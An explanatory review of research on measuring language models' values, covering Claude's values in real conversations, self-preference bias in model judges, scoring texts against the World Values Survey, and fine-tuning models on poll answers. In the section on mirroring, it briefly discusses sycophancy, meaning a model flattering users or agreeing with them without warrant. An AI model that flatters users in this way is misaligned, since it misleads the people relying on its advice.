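Claude's values also varied with the user's. When users valued competence, Claude tended to express accountability and humility. When they valued deception, mostly in attempts to get harmful or explicit content, it expressed honesty and harm prevention. The response types summarise how Claude treated users' values:

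| Response | Share of all subjective conversations | Share of those with user values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

The right-hand column divides each share by 64.3%, the proportion of conversations in which the response prompt found a user value. The prompt for naming users' values found one in only 45.1%. The response prompt probably found more because it also counts values a user "strongly implies".

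Reframing was most common in conversations about mental health and relationships. Claude strongly resisted "moral nihilism" and "rule-breaking" unusually often, mostly when users wanted content that probably violated Anthropic's rules. Claude often supported "creative freedom" but also often resisted it, probably depending on what the user wanted to create. The figure for strong support is probably too high, because the annotators found that the labeling model overused this label when Claude wrote persuasive text on request.

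Anthropic's summary of the study, *Values in the wild*, suggests that strong resistance might reveal Claude's "deepest, most immovable values". However, developers also train models to refuse particular kinds of request, so a refusal alone does not show whether a model has a general concern about harm or has learned a rule about hacking.

The task also matters when comparing models. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3.0%. Huang and colleagues say that Opus's more "values-laden" behaviour persists when the task is the same. However, its higher rate of strong resistance does not persist. In creative writing, the rate was 7.9% for Opus and 9.4% for the main sample, and in software development it was zero and 0.7%, respectively.

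### Claude labels Claude

A Claude model assigned all the value labels by reading Claude's replies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness, since its training emphasises it. They respond that Claude may also understand the principles behind its own answers better than another model would, that the prompts do not say the assistant is Claude, and that people validated the results. The prompts for naming values don't mention Claude, but the prompt for filtering conversations does. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude is often recognisable even when it isn't named.

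Research on models as judges offers some reason for concern:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote the answers removed only about 8% of the bias.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges that check an answer against separate criteria, a task closer to value labelling. The bias was stronger when a judge recognised its own output.
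- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints, which carry no trace of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source, but telling them that a set was their own raised its score.

These experiments measured how models score quality, not how accurately Claude labels values. A direct test would have models from several companies and independent human annotators label the same public conversations. If only Claude found "helpfulness" in the shortened product titles, that label would reflect Claude's own tendencies more than the content of the reply.

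### Later models and other languages

The study covers one company's users in one week, and its short English labels may miss distinctions that matter in other cultures. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, partly addresses these limits by covering 309,815 subjective conversations, divided equally among three newer models and 20 languages. The researchers reduced the 3,307 value names to 339, had Claude mark each as present or absent in each conversation, and looked for values that tend to appear together. They found four axes, including warmth versus rigor and deference versus caution.

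After adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's values, they found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. Differences between models were small. On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If positions are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet conversation only about 61% of the time.

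This extends the original study but doesn't replicate it independently, since a Claude model again assigned the labels. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. Anthropic tested for language bias in the labelling using 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule it out.

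In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026), a researcher outside Anthropic, gave 55 items from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet, both as survey questions and as requests for advice. Claude's answers most resembled those of people in Northern European and English-speaking countries.

### Does an expressed value guide the answer?

Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that *appears* to influence a response, and they say they judge this from observable behaviour, not from claims about the model's internals. This definition is reasonable for describing conversations, but it doesn't establish that the value caused the response. If Claude writes a prayer on request, the model extracting values may label it "religious devotion". The researchers accept that devotion shapes the prayer but doubt that Claude can be said to hold the value.

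In the poem example, Claude might advise against the lie because of a general tendency towards honesty, or because advice columns in its training data usually advise against such lies. One could test which explanation is right by changing the situation. If honesty guides the answer, Claude should also be frank when the user shows it her *own* bad poem, and should need a stronger reason to help with a lie than with a harmless surprise.

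*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) presents twelve models with more than 300,000 scenarios in which they have to put one value ahead of another. Anthropic reports that in the cases where the models disagreed most, Claude models put "ethical responsibility" first more consistently than the others did. These choices reveal priorities, which a list of labels from ordinary conversations cannot do. *VAL-Bench* (2025) tests whether the beliefs a model expresses are consistent, because an answer that changes with the wording is weak evidence of any value.

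### What mirroring shows about steerable pluralism

Huang and colleagues count Claude as mirroring a value when the same label appears on both sides of a conversation, as "kindness" does in the exchange about the poem. In the second sample, Claude mirrored a value in 20.1% of supportive conversations, 15.3% of those with reframing and 1.2% of those with strong resistance. The last figure is unsurprising because the prompt defines strong resistance partly as promoting opposing values.

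Some mirroring would happen by chance. When users expressed professionalism, Claude did too in 69.1% of conversations, but it expressed professionalism in 22.9% of conversations overall. The figure for self-compassion, 68.2%, is stronger evidence of mirroring because Claude rarely expresses that value otherwise. The prompt also includes an instruction to look for places where Claude endorses the user's values. If a user asks for an efficient plan and gets one, the model may label both sides "efficiency" only because Claude did the task.

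Mirroring also does not show whether the user influenced Claude or Claude influenced the user. The researchers assume that the user mainly influences Claude, because the user speaks first, but their data do not record who raised a value first. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 people, conversations with language models temporarily shifted participants' own priorities towards a more personal focus.

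Mirroring also differs from sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes as agreeing with users even when agreement is unwarranted. Claude can share the user's concern for kindness and still advise against the lie, or flatter her by calling her plan perfect without naming any value she holds. Anthropic says the results do not make clear which cases of mirroring are appropriate and which are sycophantic.

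Huang and colleagues see "a kind of value pluralism" in the way Claude adapts to different users. Adapting the vocabulary is not enough for steerable pluralism. Suppose one user says that kindness matters most to her, another says that honesty does, and Claude tells both to find something true to praise. Claude may mirror each user's value, but the values haven't affected its advice. Wu and Bodhwani's test for steering would apply here, with the user's stated value as the instruction. The test would have to include values that Claude tends to resist, since a model that adapts only to values its developer approves of is steerable only within those limits.

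## Comparing texts with the World Values Survey

*Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) scores free text on one of the World Values Survey's own axes, which runs from traditional to secular-rational values. This makes it possible to compare a chatbot's values with those of a population, such as people in Japan or Nigeria. A label such as "thoroughness", which describes how a chatbot replied, doesn't allow this comparison because the survey has no question about how much people value thoroughness.

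### Turning survey items into statements

The method builds on textual entailment, a standard task in language processing in which a program decides whether a text (the premise) implies a statement (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For example, "She sold her car on Monday" implies "She used to own a car".

Comparing texts with value statements requires a looser relation than entailment. "I pray before every meal" supports "God is very important in my life" but doesn't imply it, because the speaker may pray out of habit. Benkler and colleagues call this looser relation value resonance. Their classifier marks a text as resonating with a statement (1), neutral (0) or conflicting with it (−1). To build it, they fine-tuned a RoBERTa model that could already recognise entailment on the World Value Corpus, a dataset of texts paired with value statements.

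These marks show whether a text supports or opposes a statement, which a label like "care" does not. For example, "Friends owe each other the truth" would conflict with the statement "It is fine to lie about a friend's poem", while a defence of the lie would resonate with it.

### Placing a text on the axis

The researchers chose five survey items that define the traditional end of the axis and wrote a statement for each. Each item is weighted by its factor loading, which measures how strongly people's answers to that item correlate with their position on the axis. An invented example of a text to compare is "I thank God every morning and I'm proud of my country, but abortion is a woman's own decision."

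| Statement | Weight | Mark | Weight × mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Obedience and faith matter more for a child than independence and determination | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | 0.61 | −1 | −0.61 |
| I have a strong sense of national pride | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority would be good | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 0.70 − 0.61 + 0.60 = 0.69 towards the traditional pole. A text that resonated with all five statements would reach 3.03, so this one leans only mildly traditional. Traditional texts have positive sums in this calculation, but the paper's charts put the traditional pole below zero, so this text would appear at −0.69.

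To place survey respondents on the same axis, Benkler and colleagues rescaled each answer to a value from −1 to 1, with the scale's midpoint at 0, and applied the same weights.

### A moderate view that contradicts both extremes

The five statements are strongly worded, so moderate texts can get misleading scores. "God is moderately important to me" conflicts with "God is very important in my life", which moves the text 0.70 towards the secular pole. But the text also conflicts with the opposite statement, "God is irrelevant to my life". If the researchers had used only secular statements, the same text would have moved 0.70 towards the traditional pole.

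Both marks are defensible, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't fix the problem. The researchers instead wrote an opposite for each statement, scored every text against both sets and gave each set half the weight. The moderate sentence's two conflicts then cancel out, and it scores 0. The invented text about God and abortion still scores 0.69 if its marks on the opposite statements are exactly reversed. In the experiment, marks often weren't exactly reversed, because many texts conflicted with one statement but were neutral to its opposite.

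Scores based on both sets varied less from text to text than scores based on either set alone. Benkler and colleagues take this as a sign of greater accuracy, but averaging two scores usually narrows their spread whether or not it makes them more accurate. Testing accuracy would require comparing the scores with people's independent placements of the same texts on the axis. The combined score also fails to distinguish someone to whom God is moderately important from someone who never mentions God, since both get a 0 on that item.

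### A model playing people from eight countries

The experiment used text-davinci-003, a 2022 model that OpenAI has since retired. In each prompt, the researchers told it to answer an ethnographic interviewer as a particular kind of person, such as a 40-year-old Nigerian woman. They combined eight nationalities, each from a different cluster on the cultural map, with six ages and two sexes. They also left out one or two of these traits in some prompts, for a total of 188 descriptions.

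The model answered five open questions based on the survey items, such as how it felt about abortion. A sixth, general question was about which beliefs, practices or aspirations were fundamental to the person's life. The model gave 50 answers to each question for each of the 188 descriptions, for a total of 188 × 6 × 50 = 56,400. All prompts were in English. In first trials with translated prompts, the model either gave very similar results or refused to answer meaningfully.

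The comparison with real respondents uses only a small part of this material. Benkler and colleagues took the 96 descriptions that specified all three traits and only the answers to the general question, which leaves 96 × 50 = 4,800 answers. They reasoned that these would show which values the model considered most important for each group. In every country, they compared the model's average score for each combination of age and sex with the average for survey respondents:

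| Country | Explained variance (R²) | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Czech Republic | 0.57 | 1.78 |
| Romania | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Venezuela | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Germany | 0.41 | 1.45 |
| Japan | 0.08 | 2.18 |
| Vietnam | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Nigeria | 0.01 | 0.31 |

R² is the share of the differences between a country's groups that the model's scores account for. It doesn't reflect whether those scores are too high or too low overall, which the error column does. The model placed Czechs much too far towards tradition but followed the differences among them fairly well. For Nigeria, it got the overall level about right but missed the differences between young and old or men and women. For Japan, it did badly on both measures.

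Benkler and colleagues conclude that the model performs poorly on perspectives from outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The three lowest R² values are consistent with this conclusion, but Venezuela's is slightly higher than Germany's. Each R² is also based on only about 12 averages, too few to rank countries with similar values.

The survey itself may explain part of the pattern. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites the political scientists Alemán and Woods, who warn that the survey's value scales may not measure the same thing from country to country outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If the five items don't measure a single value in Nigeria or Vietnam as they do in the United States, no model could match a score that adds them up. This would not explain the result for Japan, which is an advanced post-industrial democracy.

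### Answers that were too alike

Within each group, the model's scores varied much less than those of real respondents. Most were also more traditional than the respondents' median, except in Nigeria, Venezuela and the youngest age group.

The design probably exaggerates the concentration. One setting limited the model's choice of each word to the most likely candidates, those that together made up half the probability, which made repeated answers more alike. The general question matters even more, because every survey respondent had answered all five items, while a model's answer about faith and family may never mention abortion, national pride or authority. Each missing topic counts as 0, which pulls the total towards the middle. A fairer test would ask people the same open question and run the classifier on their answers.

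The paper's finding about age needs similar care. The model portrayed older people as more traditional, while older survey respondents were slightly more secular than younger ones, even about the importance of God. The researchers seem to have pooled the eight countries for this comparison. In such a pool, a large share of the older respondents come from ageing, secular countries such as Japan and Germany, and many of the younger ones come from Nigeria. That alone could make older people look more secular, even if they were more traditional than the young in every country.

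### Newer models on the same map

The closest test of current models uses their estimates of survey answers instead of free text. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models to estimate what share of adults in each of 40 countries would choose each answer to ten survey questions. They used these estimates to calculate each country's position on both axes of the cultural map.

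| Model | Average distance from the latest survey position | Lean on the traditional–secular axis (negative is traditional) | Spread of countries on that axis (1 = as in the survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | −0.05 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | +0.07 | 0.89 |

For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map. When the prompt named no country, the models were off by 0.49 to 0.62, so naming the country removed more than 60% of the error. These models therefore pass Wu and Bodhwani's test for steering on national averages.

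Some of the old weaknesses remain in a milder form. Three of the four models still lean slightly towards tradition, and Japan has the third-largest average error of the 40 countries, after Thailand and South Korea. Only Claude clearly placed countries too close together on this axis. However, not all language models lean towards tradition by default. When Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, gave the survey questions to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B without assigning it a persona, its answers fell in the secular and self-expression quarter of the map.

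The models' placements of countries are also out of date. When the prompt gave no year, the placements most resembled survey results that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest ones. Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model estimate covered only 45% to 68% of the distance.

None of this shows how much models have improved at Benkler and colleagues' task, because estimating a survey result is different from writing as a member of the population. A model may have learned from published results that Japan is a secular country and still give a Japanese character devout opinions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns that a model's survey answers may not match the values in the texts it writes, and its researchers know of no method for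 tackling this. As a start, one could ask a model a survey question and an open question on the same topic, score the open answer with the value resonance classifier, and compare the two. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method between survey questions and open questions, placing models on the map by their answers to scenarios built around the survey's items.

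Recent evidence also suggests that simulated people are still too alike. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real respondents from 63 countries. In nearly all comparisons for three of the models, country explained a larger share of the variation in answers than it does among people. That can happen because the models exaggerate differences between countries, leave out disagreement within them, or both. Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer brought the overall distribution much closer to the human one. But even the most accurate model predicted only 28% of individual answers correctly, while a simple table of the most common answer for each demographic group got 39% right. In a different setting, *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) also found that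 model answers varied much less than human ones under every condition, though more information in the prompt increased the variation.

### Letting the text supply the statements

A scorer that uses survey items can only find the values somebody thought to ask about. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, therefore had a language model extract new statements from the texts themselves. This is open-ended extraction, but its output is full sentences instead of names such as "honesty". The sentences, which the paper calls themes, come in three types. From a discussion of the friend's poem, the system might extract:

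- an observation, which presents something as fact, whether or not it is true ("People notice false praise");
- an evaluation, which judges something ("False praise is condescending");
- an agenda, which states what should or shouldn't happen ("Friends should tell each other the truth").

People can agree or disagree with each theme, as they can with a survey item, so the system feeds the themes back into the resonance classifier as new hypotheses. It then calculates what share of the texts support each theme and what share contradict it. The extractor also records whether the view is held by the writer or by someone else mentioned in the text, which the value labels for news sentences did not show.

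The researchers trained a new DeBERTa-based classifier on 19,804 pairs of text and statement. The pairs came from the World Value Corpus, from a dataset of people's stances on various topics, and from the researchers' own annotations. On the test portion of the World Value Corpus, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.97, matching an earlier RoBERTa model. On two sets of tweets from a 2016 stance-detection contest, which were not among its training sources, it scored 0.78 and 0.71, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 for the contest's winners. Anyone who applies the classifier to a new kind of text should expect results closer to its scores on the tweets than to 0.97.

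To train the extractor, three annotators wrote down the themes in 512 paragraphs from news articles, academic journals, social media and interviews. Friedman and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-2, on 480 of the paragraphs and kept 32 for validation. Two judges then rated the themes from 1 to 5, and also rated how complete and how concise each set was. They did not know whether a person or a model had extracted the themes, and their guesses were no better than chance.

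One of the two human annotators got significantly higher ratings than every model, both for agendas and for themes overall, so the researchers go somewhat too far in concluding that the system extracts values as well as people do. The other differences between people and the fine-tuned models were not significant, but 32 paragraphs are too few to rule out differences that matter in practice. GPT-4, which worked from 12 examples without fine-tuning, was significantly less concise than the others.

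### Interviews about colostrum

Friedman and colleagues tried the whole system on interviews with mothers in India about colostrum, the thick, often yellow milk mothers produce just after giving birth. Interviewers had asked why a woman might feed it to her newborn and why she might choose cow's milk instead. The researchers analyzed 25 documents for each choice.

In the documents about choosing cow's milk, the most widely supported themes were that colostrum is "dirty", that it may cause fever or vomiting, and that women might not know its benefits. The documents in favour of colostrum contradicted all three. Both sets supported the statements that mother's milk is healthy and that cow's milk is clean.

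A detector with a fixed list would probably have labelled both sets "care", since both are about keeping a baby healthy. The extracted themes show that the two sides disagree largely about what colostrum does to a newborn. This matters for a chatbot that advises new mothers, because the belief that colostrum makes babies ill is a factual claim with strong medical evidence against it. An Overton-pluralistic reply that presented it as one value among others would create false balance.

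The same analysis of comments by GPT-4 is harder to interpret. The researchers told the model to argue for or against standardised tests in college admissions, and for or against government regulation of business. Both sides of the first debate supported fair admissions, and both sides of the second considered monopolies harmful. But since GPT-4 wrote every comment, real people on the two sides may not share these views.

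### Why a text's values may not be its author's

The interviews also show how an extracted value can differ from the speaker's own. The question was why *a woman* might choose cow's milk, so a mother who answers that some women think colostrum is dirty may still have fed it to all her own children. Friedman and colleagues tell users to treat extracted values only as "plausible value implications" and warn against attributing them to a text's author. They also rule out using the method to judge people morally or to classify them by their commitments. The extractor's notes about who holds a view need the same caution, because they record how a paragraph reads rather than what anyone believes.

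When a language model writes as a Nigerian woman, the text shows how the model portrays Nigerian women, which is what a test of steerable pluralism needs to measure. The text is not evidence of what Nigerian women value or of any values the model itself has. Benkler and colleagues call their subject moral value pluralism, but their experiment tests steerable pluralism. The score can reveal a poor portrayal but does not correct it, which is one reason other researchers train models directly on survey answers.

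## Training a model to predict poll answers

The 2022 model was only prompted to answer as people from eight countries. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on a group's poll answers. This lowers the error in predicting answers to new US poll questions by roughly a third or more compared with prompting. The fine-tuned models are still much less accurate than a real poll, and correctly predicting people's answers does not show what they value.

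### From testing models on polls to training them

OpinionQA is a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 60 US groups, such as Democrats and people over 65. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public. Given a question with options A to D, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (piece of text). The researchers took the probabilities of the four letters, rescaled them to add up to 1, and compared them with the poll results.

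Each of the 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the population as a whole than any model did, and on most topics the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. One model, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of the probability on a single option. Telling a model which group to represent brought its answers slightly closer to that group's, but the groups it had matched worst by default generally remained the worst matched.

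Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, tried to model a group's opinions more closely by training on what its members read or watch. They fine-tuned BERT on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR, then had it fill in blanks, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". They divided the probability of each word and its synonyms by the probability from ordinary BERT, so that the score reflected what the news had changed.

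These scores correlated at 0.46 with the share of the outlet's audience who gave that answer in a Pew poll, compared with 0.27 for ordinary BERT. The news clearly adds information, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the answers (0.46² ≈ 0.21). The method also needs groups that differ in their news sources, so it is hard to apply to groups such as people without a high school diploma.

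### SubPOP and its loss

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, train models directly on poll answers. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each matching a group with its distribution of answers to one question. The 3,229 training questions come from 53 Pew polls. The other 133, kept for testing, come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Each of the 22 groups is defined by a single trait, such as region, education, party or religion. The researchers also tested their models on about 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA, all from polls outside the training set.

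The goal is distributional pluralism, with the population named in the prompt. Each prompt first gives the group as the answer to an earlier question ("Which part of the United States do you currently live in?" "South") and then asks the poll question. Suppose this question is how acceptable it is to lie to a friend about her poem. The table shows invented poll results for Southerners and the predictions of three models:

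| Answer | Poll | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Always acceptable | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| B. Usually acceptable | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.990 |
| C. Rarely acceptable | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| D. Never acceptable | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Wasserstein distance (steps) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

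A loss is the number that training tries to lower. SubPOP's loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution h to the model's distribution m:

D(h‖m) = Σ h(a) × ln(h(a) / m(a))

The sum runs over all the answers a. For Model 1, answers C and D add 0, because the prediction is exact and ln 1 = 0. The other two answers give 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ −0.18 + 0.46, or about 0.27.

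"Forward" means that the loss weights each answer by the share of people who chose it, so the loss is large when many people chose an answer to which the model gives very little probability. Model 3 is the only one of the three that ranks the most popular answer first, but it has the worst loss because half the respondents chose something to which it gives almost no probability. Text-davinci-003 made the same mistake on OpinionQA.

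The researchers averaged this loss over all question-group pairs. They started from base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They trained these models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights unchanged.

Training on the full distribution of each group's answers, instead of only the most common answer, greatly reduces error. Llama 2 7B's average error on OpinionQA was 0.106 when trained on the full distributions and 0.163 when trained on only the most common answers.

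### Counting steps between answers

The Kullback–Leibler divergence ignores the order of the options, but in the question about the poem, "usually acceptable" is closer to "always acceptable" than to "never acceptable". Suh and colleagues therefore measure a trained model's error with the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order into account. It is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves.

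Correcting Model 1 means moving 0.3 one step, from A to B, so its distance is 0.3. Correcting Model 2 means moving 0.4 two steps, from D to B, so its distance is 0.8. Both models miss the most common answer, so a score based on that alone would be the same for both. It would also rank Model 3 first, although Model 3 is almost twice as far from the poll as Model 1.

SubPOP's formula counts steps, as above. OpinionQA also divides by the largest possible number of steps, here three, which turns 0.3 and 0.8 into 0.10 and 0.27. The SubPOP paper doesn't say whether it divides its reported averages this way, but their small size suggests it does. Comparisons between methods on the same test hold either way.

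The researchers also tried the Wasserstein distance as the loss. It produced about the same Wasserstein error on validation questions as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they kept because it also works for answers that have no order.

### Results on new questions

The table shows the Wasserstein distance from the poll answers, averaged over all questions and the 22 groups. "Best prompt" is the most accurate of four ways of prompting the model without fine-tuning it.

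| Predictor | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

For comparison, a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability, has an error of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. The researchers also repeatedly drew new samples from the real respondents and compared them with the original results. These samples had errors of 0.031 and 0.033, about what a repeat of the poll would produce.

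When prompted with a group's name, Llama 2 7B did hardly better than the uniform guess. Fine-tuning made it more accurate than the prompted Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size. Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B reduced its error on OpinionQA by 32%. This closed about two fifths of the gap to the resampled humans, but the model's error was still three times theirs. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of "up to 46%", but in its main results the largest reduction relative to the best prompt is 42%.

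The gains on the General Social Survey are particularly encouraging, because that survey has its own respondents, question style and methods. A model that had only learned the habits of Pew's questionnaires would have done worse there. (Modular Pluralism, with its six community models, had an error of 0.285 on OpinionQA, worse than the uniform guess.)

However, the test gives little evidence of how well the model predicts future opinion. Twelve of the 14 OpinionQA polls are older than every poll in the training set, and the General Social Survey questions date from 2022, within the period that the training polls cover. Pollsters would mostly want to predict answers that nobody has given yet. The prompted models in the comparison are also old, and current models' answers would probably be closer to the poll results even before training on polls.

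### New groups and more data

Fine-tuning helped all 22 groups by similar amounts. For Llama 2 7B, it closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between prompting and the resampled humans. It did almost as well for groups missing from the training data, closing 43% of the gap on average. SubPOP's training set contains no age groups, yet the error for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096. The error fell least for people of "other" race (0.180 to 0.144) and Orthodox Christians (0.221 to 0.180).

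The model might have improved only by learning how Americans in general answer polls. To check, the researchers named one group in the prompt and compared the prediction with the real answers of another. If the model uses the group's name, the error should grow as the two groups become less alike. The error did grow this way across six levels of education, only two of which were in the training data, while the base model showed no such pattern. So the fine-tuned model does use the group's name, but showing how much of the gain comes from this would require a comparison with a model trained only on national totals.

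Prediction errors are larger for small groups, partly because the polls themselves are less reliable for them, which training can't fix. Muslims, for example, made up 0.7% of respondents in one of the Pew polls. The fine-tuned Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.144 for Muslims and 0.079 for Democrats. Resampling the poll respondents gave errors of 0.089 for Muslims and 0.016 for Democrats.

More training data helped, with diminishing returns. Three models trained on a random quarter of SubPOP's training set achieved 72% to 78% of the improvement they got from all of it. Suh and colleagues fitted a trend line and estimated that Mistral 7B would reach an error of 0.07 with 25 times as much data. That would take about 1,300 more polls of the same kind, and Pew runs about 20 a year. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because their largest training set was only four times the size of their smallest.

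### Can predictions replace interviews?

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), a team that includes one of SubPOP's creators, later gave SubPOP's training a harder test in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They used models fine-tuned on SubPOP to predict how several hundred people had answered two Pew questions from polls later than any in the training set. In one, people compared their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and in the other, they rated how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major decisions.

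The predicted averages were off by 45% for the first question, or about 1.4 points on a six-point scale, and by 33% for the second. Models without the fine-tuning, prompted with the same people's demographic details, were off by 48% and 31%, so fine-tuning made no clear difference. On a third task, estimating how many calories people eat in a day, the error was 181%, but SubPOP trains a model to choose answer letters, not to estimate quantities.

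This test differed from the earlier ones, which may explain why its results seem to contradict theirs. Krsteski and colleagues used two opinion questions instead of hundreds, and scored the average answer instead of the distribution. Their data also described people by 25 traits, while SubPOP's training prompts mention one. Even so, a pollster with a single new question would be in much the same position as these researchers, and could not have relied on the model.

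Biased predictions can still be useful if a few interviews correct them. In prediction-powered inference, researchers first have a model predict the answers of a large number of people whose demographic details they know. They then interview a small sample and measure how far the predictions for that sample were off:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

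Suppose the model predicts that 70% of 10,000 people approve of lying about the poem. In a sample of 100, it predicts 68%, but only 58% approve. The corrected estimate is 70% + (58% − 68%) = 60%. On average, the correction removes the model's bias, whether the model overestimates or underestimates approval.

With 100 human answers and a version of this method that gives less weight to unhelpful predictions, the errors of the SubPOP-trained models fell to between 3% and 4% on all three tasks. But nearly all of this accuracy came from the human answers. The predictions raised the effective sample size by less than 2% on each task, equivalent to interviewing one or two more people.

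*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) reports somewhat larger gains. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 outcomes from the General Social Survey and a national health survey, using census data for people who weren't interviewed. The gain depends on R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. With n interviews, the effective sample size is about n / (1 − R²), so a predictor that explains 10% of the variation makes 1,000 interviews about as informative as 1,111.

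More conventional machine-learning models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by 7% to 12%, and language models increased it by less. Gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health. Both sets of results fit Wei and Zhu's conclusion that AI predictions can add to surveys but can't replace them. Saving about a tenth of the interviews is still worthwhile when each one is expensive.

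*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) describes a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged. It prompts the model in several ways and mixes the answers in proportions that fit known survey results. In one test, the paper reports lower errors for the mixtures (about 0.009 to 0.013) than for a model trained on SubPOP (0.025). The mixtures had an advantage because they were fitted to another wave of the same survey, while the SubPOP-trained model was not trained on any of that survey's data.

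### Option order and wording

A model's answer can change even when the meaning of the question does not. In their review *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe experiments that reordered the options, swapped their letters, added typos or paraphrased the question. They warn that different ways of questioning a model can lead to different conclusions about its opinions.

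Suppose a model gives 60% probability to option A regardless of what option A is. On a question about lying, its answers will seem permissive if the first option is "always acceptable" and strict if the list is reversed. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and other prompt formats, and their conclusions held. But those conclusions are based on averages over many questions, so the answers to individual questions may still have changed.

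SubPOP addresses part of this objection. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was strongly biased toward particular answer letters, such as A, which gave it an error of 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than a uniform guess. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.109, so it must have removed most of that bias, at least for questions in their usual layout.

Suh and colleagues report no test with the options in a different order. Polls tend to list options from one extreme to the other, so a model could learn that the second option is often popular without relying much on its content. Reversing the options at test time would show whether a model had done this. The researchers also fine-tuned with only one prompt format, although the format had a large effect before fine-tuning. Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.138 when the prompt gave the group as an answer to an earlier question, but 0.209 when the prompt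 told it to answer as if it belonged to the group.

A model's predictions should change with a question's wording as much as people's answers do. If using a harsher word for a lie lowers approval of it by 10 percentage points, an accurate model's prediction should also drop by 10 points.

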